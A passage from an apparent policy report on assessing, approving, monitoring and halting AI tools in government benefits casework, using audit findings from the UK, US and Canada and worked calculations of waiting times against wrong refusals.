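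The sample should include cases the tool couldn't process. A case assigned to the AI group should stay there in the analysis even if someone discards its summary, since that will also happen in normal use. Under this rule, the 9% of summaries that specialists removed from the Home Office pilot would have counted in the tool's results, along with the time officials spent reading those transcripts.

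## Writing the comparison into approval and monitoring

A good trial shows how the AI compares with caseworkers, but managers can still approve the system on other grounds and never look at the result again. To prevent this, an agency can include the comparison in its assessment form, the terms of approval and the monitoring plan.

### Questions for the form

Existing official forms cover parts of the comparison. Six questions, in this order, would cover all of it:

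| Question | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| **1. How long do people wait now, and how often does the agency decide wrongly?** | Two years of monthly records, and blind second decisions on a random sample of old files | The agency's statisticians, with an outside reviewer for the sample |
| **2. What will those figures be over the AI's expected life if the agency doesn't use it?** | Forecasts of claims and staff, including recruits and reforms that already have funding | A budget analyst who doesn't work on the project |
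| **3. What is the best non-AI alternative, and what would it cost?** | A costed plan with its expected output and errors | The manager who would run it |
| **4. How many wrong refusals, wrong grants and person-months of waiting would the AI cause or prevent?** | A silent test, a live trial, and an estimate of how large a common-cause failure could be and how long it could last | The panel that judged the caseworkers' decisions, without the supplier |
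| **5. Who gains and who loses?** | Waits and error rates by group, for every option | Organisations that represent claimants |
| **6. Does any option cause a harm that no benefit can offset?** | A legal review of the present process as well as the AI | A lawyer who doesn't advise the project team |

The agency should answer the first three questions, and date the answers, before the project team sees any test results.

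Some agencies will struggle to answer the first question. The National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity* reports that British departments know what their services cost in total, but some don't know how much of that cost comes from working around inflexible systems and poor data. An agency that lacks a figure should write "not known" and give a date by which it will have one.

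Answering the second question takes more than counting new recruits. DWP runs Access to Work, which pays for support that disabled people need in their jobs. According to the National Audit Office (NAO) report *Processing delays and backlogs in Access to Work affect job security*, DWP raised the scheme's staff from 247 in 2021–22 to 588 in 2024–25. Demand rose too, and the NAO doesn't expect the backlog to fall much without a change of policy, a bigger budget or higher productivity. A forecast based on staff numbers alone would have been far too hopeful. An assessor can also use those three remedies as a starting list of alternatives for the third question.

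For the fourth, the agency shouldn't rely on its own tests. Canada's Auditor General put six tax questions to the tax agency's chatbot, which got two right, while other public AI tools got five, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. The tax agency has since upgraded the chatbot and reports about 90% accuracy, but that figure comes from its own pre-release tests. Six questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results justify more testing by someone outside the agency.

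British officials already have a legal reason to answer the fifth question. The UK government reminds them that equality law requires them to consider how each option affects people with different protected characteristics, both when they draw up a long list and when they shorten it.

### Which standard to apply

The agency can't use the answers to reach a decision until it says how good the AI has to be. Four standards are common, and the same system can meet some and fail others. In the worked comparison, the benefits agency could use its AI for every claim, or it could have caseworkers alone decide claims from people with fluctuating conditions, who would suffer all the extra wrong refusals if the AI were used for every claim. The table uses the trade-off rate of 87 and shows each option's net gain in person-months of waiting over two years.

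| Standard | AI for every claim | AI for all but fluctuating conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **No worse than now on any measure** | Fails, because wrong refusals rise from 8% to 9% | Passes |
| **No worse than now overall** | Passes, with a net gain of about 192,000 | Passes, with a net gain of about 389,000 |
| **Better than now by 20% of present waiting** | Fails, at 13% | Passes, at 27% |
| **No group worse off** | Fails | Passes, if the excluded claims don't wait longer |
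| **Better than the best alternative (hiring, with a net gain of 288,000)** | Fails | Passes |

The standard "no worse than now" has two rows because it is ambiguous. An agency that adopts it has to say whether a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another.

A margin protects claimants against mistakes in the estimates, but a round number like 20% is arbitrary. The agency could instead require the AI to pass the comparison at the highest error rate that the trial hasn't ruled out. If that rate is two percentage points above the caseworkers' rather than one, using the AI for every claim is worse than the present process by about 48,000 person-months.

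Chance alone can also make a system appear to break the rule that no group may be worse off. If an agency checks 20 unaffected groups, and each has a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. The agency should name the groups in advance, state how large a loss would count, and collect more cases for any group that appears to lose.

Comparison with the best alternative is the most demanding standard in principle, but an agency can pass it easily by leaving good alternatives off the list. A reasonable rule would require the AI to do better overall than the best alternative the agency could fund, leave no named group materially worse off, and cause none of the harms that bar a system outright.

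### The precedent from automated vehicles

Regulators of self-driving cars have faced a similar choice. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed 20 rules to the government. Under the second, licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Open Road Law Blog, *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough*, 2019). The commission called this a positive balance of risks.

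The same rule gives the protection of individuals priority over other utilitarian considerations. A positive balance is therefore a minimum condition for a licence, and a manufacturer that meets it could still be refused one for other reasons.

A 2020 report for the European Commission called for more protection for people outside the car. Reed et al. (2021) quote its recommendation that automated vehicles should not increase physical harm to their users or to other road users, compared with a benchmark for conventional driving. If a new car saved ten passengers but killed five more pedestrians and cyclists, it would reduce total deaths but fail a test applied to each group.

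Agencies can borrow the ideas of naming a human benchmark before approval and checking the result for each group. But the analogy fails in several ways. A car maker can't make human drivers worse, whereas an agency can make its own benchmark easier to beat by cutting staff. The road comparison has deaths and injuries on both sides, while an agency has to weigh waiting against wrong refusals. Serious crashes also come to light without a special search, but many wrong refusals don't.

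The German rule compares automated cars with human driving and doesn't require a comparison with better buses or lower speed limits. For a benefits agency, the comparison with improvements that don't involve AI is often the most important part of the assessment. Claimants are also entitled to reasons and a hearing, which crash statistics don't cover. In one respect the agency has more freedom than the car maker, because it can correct many of its mistakes on appeal.

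### Expiry and the promised fall in waiting

An expiry date on the approval requires the agency to show that the AI should continue, instead of leaving critics to prove that it should stop.

The approval should last long enough for appeals to finish. If the benefits agency takes ten months to correct a wrong refusal, a review after a year will have final results only for claims decided in the first two months. A two-year approval would allow a review of the first 14 months of decisions, with earlier checks on waiting times and on errors in a sample of decisions. A major change to the model should end the approval early.

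Somebody also has to collect the evidence before the approval runs out, so the approval should name the evaluator and set aside money for the work. Britain's Evaluation Task Force (2026), a government unit that can attach evaluation conditions to spending proposals, says the share of major projects with good evaluation plans rose from 8% in 2019 to over 34% in 2025. Despite this large improvement, almost two-thirds still lacked good plans.

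The agency should also promise a fall in waiting that outsiders can check. A promise to cut the queue to 51,000 in six months would be easy to meet if claims fell and hard to meet if they rose. The benefits agency could instead commit to a formula based on its promised 11,500 decisions a month:

promised queue = 60,000 + claims received since the start − 11,500 × months since the start

If 63,000 claims arrive in six months, the agency has promised a queue of 54,000. If 58,000 people are waiting, it has made 4,000 fewer decisions than it promised, and it can't blame the extra claims. The condition should also cover the appeal queue and the error rate.

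The approval should also specify how the agency measures a wait. In late 2025, the US Social Security Administration's inspector general reviewed its telephone service. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) found in the inspector's data that callers who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes on average, about 43 minutes longer than the published "average speed of answer". Callers who hung up or got a busy signal didn't count. The Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) replied to critics that the inspector had confirmed its figures were accurate. Both accounts can be true, because a figure can be accurate under a definition that hides the longest waits. For claims, the agency should measure the wait from when it receives the application.

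### Stopping the system

A stop rule states which result will suspend the AI, who must act on it and how quickly. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests that audit committees ask how an organisation will decide to "stop, scale or redesign" a pilot. The same question applies after the pilot, when more people depend on the system.

The benefits agency could check 200 random decisions a month. It expects about 18 (9%) to be wrong refusals, and could set a rule to suspend the AI if a month's sample contains 30 or more. In the large fault described earlier, wrong refusals jump to 19%, and the sample would reach 30 in more than nine months out of ten. Without a fault, it would reach 30 in fewer than one month in 200. To detect a rise of one percentage point, the agency also has to combine results from many months.

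If two officials each spend two hours on every file, these checks will occupy about six caseworkers and cost £300,000 a year, which the agency should count as part of the cost of the AI. The agency should mark the sample within a couple of weeks, because the large fault leads to 1,150 people being wrongly refused every month it continues. Someone other than the official who promised the savings should have the power to stop the system.

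Stopping the system also does harm. Suppose the agency suspends the AI for three months, and its two-year comparison has a year left when the AI returns. During the pause, caseworkers go back to 10,000 decisions a month, so the queue grows by an extra 4,500 people and stays that much longer for the remaining year. The pause adds about 61,000 person-months of waiting, most of them after it has ended. At the trade-off rate of 87 person-months per wrong refusal, that is as bad as about 700 wrong refusals.

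The large fault would cause that many in less than three weeks, so the agency should pause the AI at once. A fault that adds ten wrong refusals a month doesn't justify a full pause, and the agency could send the affected kind of claim to caseworkers and leave the AI running for the rest. If a fault breaks one of the absolute limits, for example by producing refusals without reasons, the agency must stop the unlawful decisions whatever the consequences of the pause.

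The harm a pause does depends on whether the old process still works. Suppose experienced caseworkers have left, and their replacements have only ever edited AI drafts. Without the AI, the agency can decide only 8,500 claims a month. The same pause then causes about 122,000 person-months of delay, which is as bad as 1,400 wrong refusals. The agency therefore has a reason to tolerate twice as much harm from the AI before stopping it, even though the wording of its stop rule hasn't changed.

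One remedy is for caseworkers to take turns deciding a random 5% of claims without the AI. The agency would make about 75 fewer decisions a month, but its staff would stay in practice and it would always have a current baseline to compare with the AI.

### Signs of a manipulated comparison

An agency that wants a particular answer can get it from almost any form. A reviewer can look for these signs:

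| Abuse | Sign |
|---|---|
| **A backlog excuses weak testing** | The assessment cites the urgency of the queue but never calculates what a delay for testing would cost |
| **The baseline is frozen at the worst month** | The comparison starts at a peak, and the monthly figures before and after it are missing |
| **Savings are counted but never delivered** | The agency multiplies minutes by salaries, but neither its budget nor its output changes |
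| **Staff cuts prevent a return to the old process** | Job losses take effect before the first review of the AI |
| **One sentence dismisses the alternatives** | The rejected options have no costs, expected results or named author |

Urgency can be a fair argument if the agency puts a number on it. Three months of extra testing at the benefits agency would add about 101,000 person-months of delay over two years, which is as bad as roughly 1,160 wrong refusals. If the AI's error rate were one percentage point higher than expected, it would cause about 2,760 more wrong refusals in the same period. The agency can compare these figures, taking into account the chance that testing would find the problem. The National Audit Office lists pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls of testing AI in government.

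American disability claims show how much the starting month matters, although the improvement there wasn't attributed to an AI system. MyChesCo's *From 30 Minutes to 7*, a local news report on the telephone audit, says the backlog of initial claims fell by a third "from its June 2024 peak". The number of people waiting for a hearing after a refusal rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, according to CBPP (2026), an American think tank. Someone who saw only the first figure wouldn't know that it was measured from a peak or that the later queue had grown.

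Auditors have better evidence about savings. The National Audit Office concluded in May 2026 that AI productivity gains had not yet produced the large financial savings promised in government and business. Saving a few minutes on many tasks rarely frees a useful block of time. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the British government still expects £45 billion a year in efficiency savings from digital technology and AI.

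GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 126 uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. More than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's inventory didn't explain how the AI would benefit the agency, so nobody could later check whether it had. Outside AI, GAO also found that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had claimed savings that never happened or that it couldn't substantiate (Robles, 2026, *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*).

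The IRS also shows the danger of cutting staff first. In May 2025 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would partly make up for the agency's job losses, according to FedScoop. But the cuts also removed people who built and ran the AI. One technology team lost half its staff and paused or suspended its support for 10 of 11 AI projects. An official told GAO that the agency might not use a model for choosing tax returns to audit, because it might have nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data for retraining such models. GAO doesn't suggest that anyone cut staff to make the old process impossible to restore, but the motive doesn't change the effect on a fallback.

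The UK government warns in its appraisal guidance that officials are often tempted to skip the search for options and go straight to detailed costs and benefits. Under the method it recommends, they must write a brief paragraph for each rating, with the evidence, assumptions and sources behind it. An assessment that rejects hiring just by calling it "not scalable" falls well short of this requirement.

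### What to publish

Outsiders can't spot most of these abuses without the underlying figures. The agency should publish:

- monthly claims received, decided and waiting at every stage, including appeals, from two years before the AI
- staff numbers for the same months, and the date of any change to a definition
- the size of each error sample, how the agency chose it, and the results by group with their ranges
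- the cost and expected output of each alternative, and who estimated them
- every input to the trade-off rate, with the thresholds at which the decision would change
- each version of the AI, the dates it ran, and the result of every check under the stop rule

Break-even thresholds alone don't let readers check a comparison of costs and benefits. In a published assessment of one programme that uses automation, DWP says that costs would have to rise by 138%, or benefits fall by 58%, before the programme stopped being worthwhile. Both figures follow from a single estimate that benefits are about 2.4 times costs, so they aren't independent tests. A reader who doubts that estimate can't recalculate it from the percentages.

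The Ministry of Justice has gone further with Justice Transcribe, a tool that writes up probation officers' meetings. The February release of the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) counts over 150,000 meetings and labels its estimate of time saved "illustrative". The August release puts the total at over 1.2 million by the end of July. It also keeps a forecast separate from the observed figures and warns readers not to confuse them.

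A National Audit Office case study estimates that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Usage between the two releases was equivalent to about 2.3 million meetings a year, so the estimate implies a saving of roughly 12 minutes a meeting. That sounds plausible, but counts of meetings can't show whether officers saved that time, or whether they spent it with the people they supervise. For outsiders to tell, the ministry would have to publish how long officers spent on notes and supervision before and after they got the tool.

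Some figures have to stay private. Publishing a fraud model's exact threshold could help people evade detection, and results for a very small group could identify someone in it. In those cases the agency should say what it has withheld and give the full calculation to an outside auditor, who can publish whether the conclusion holds.
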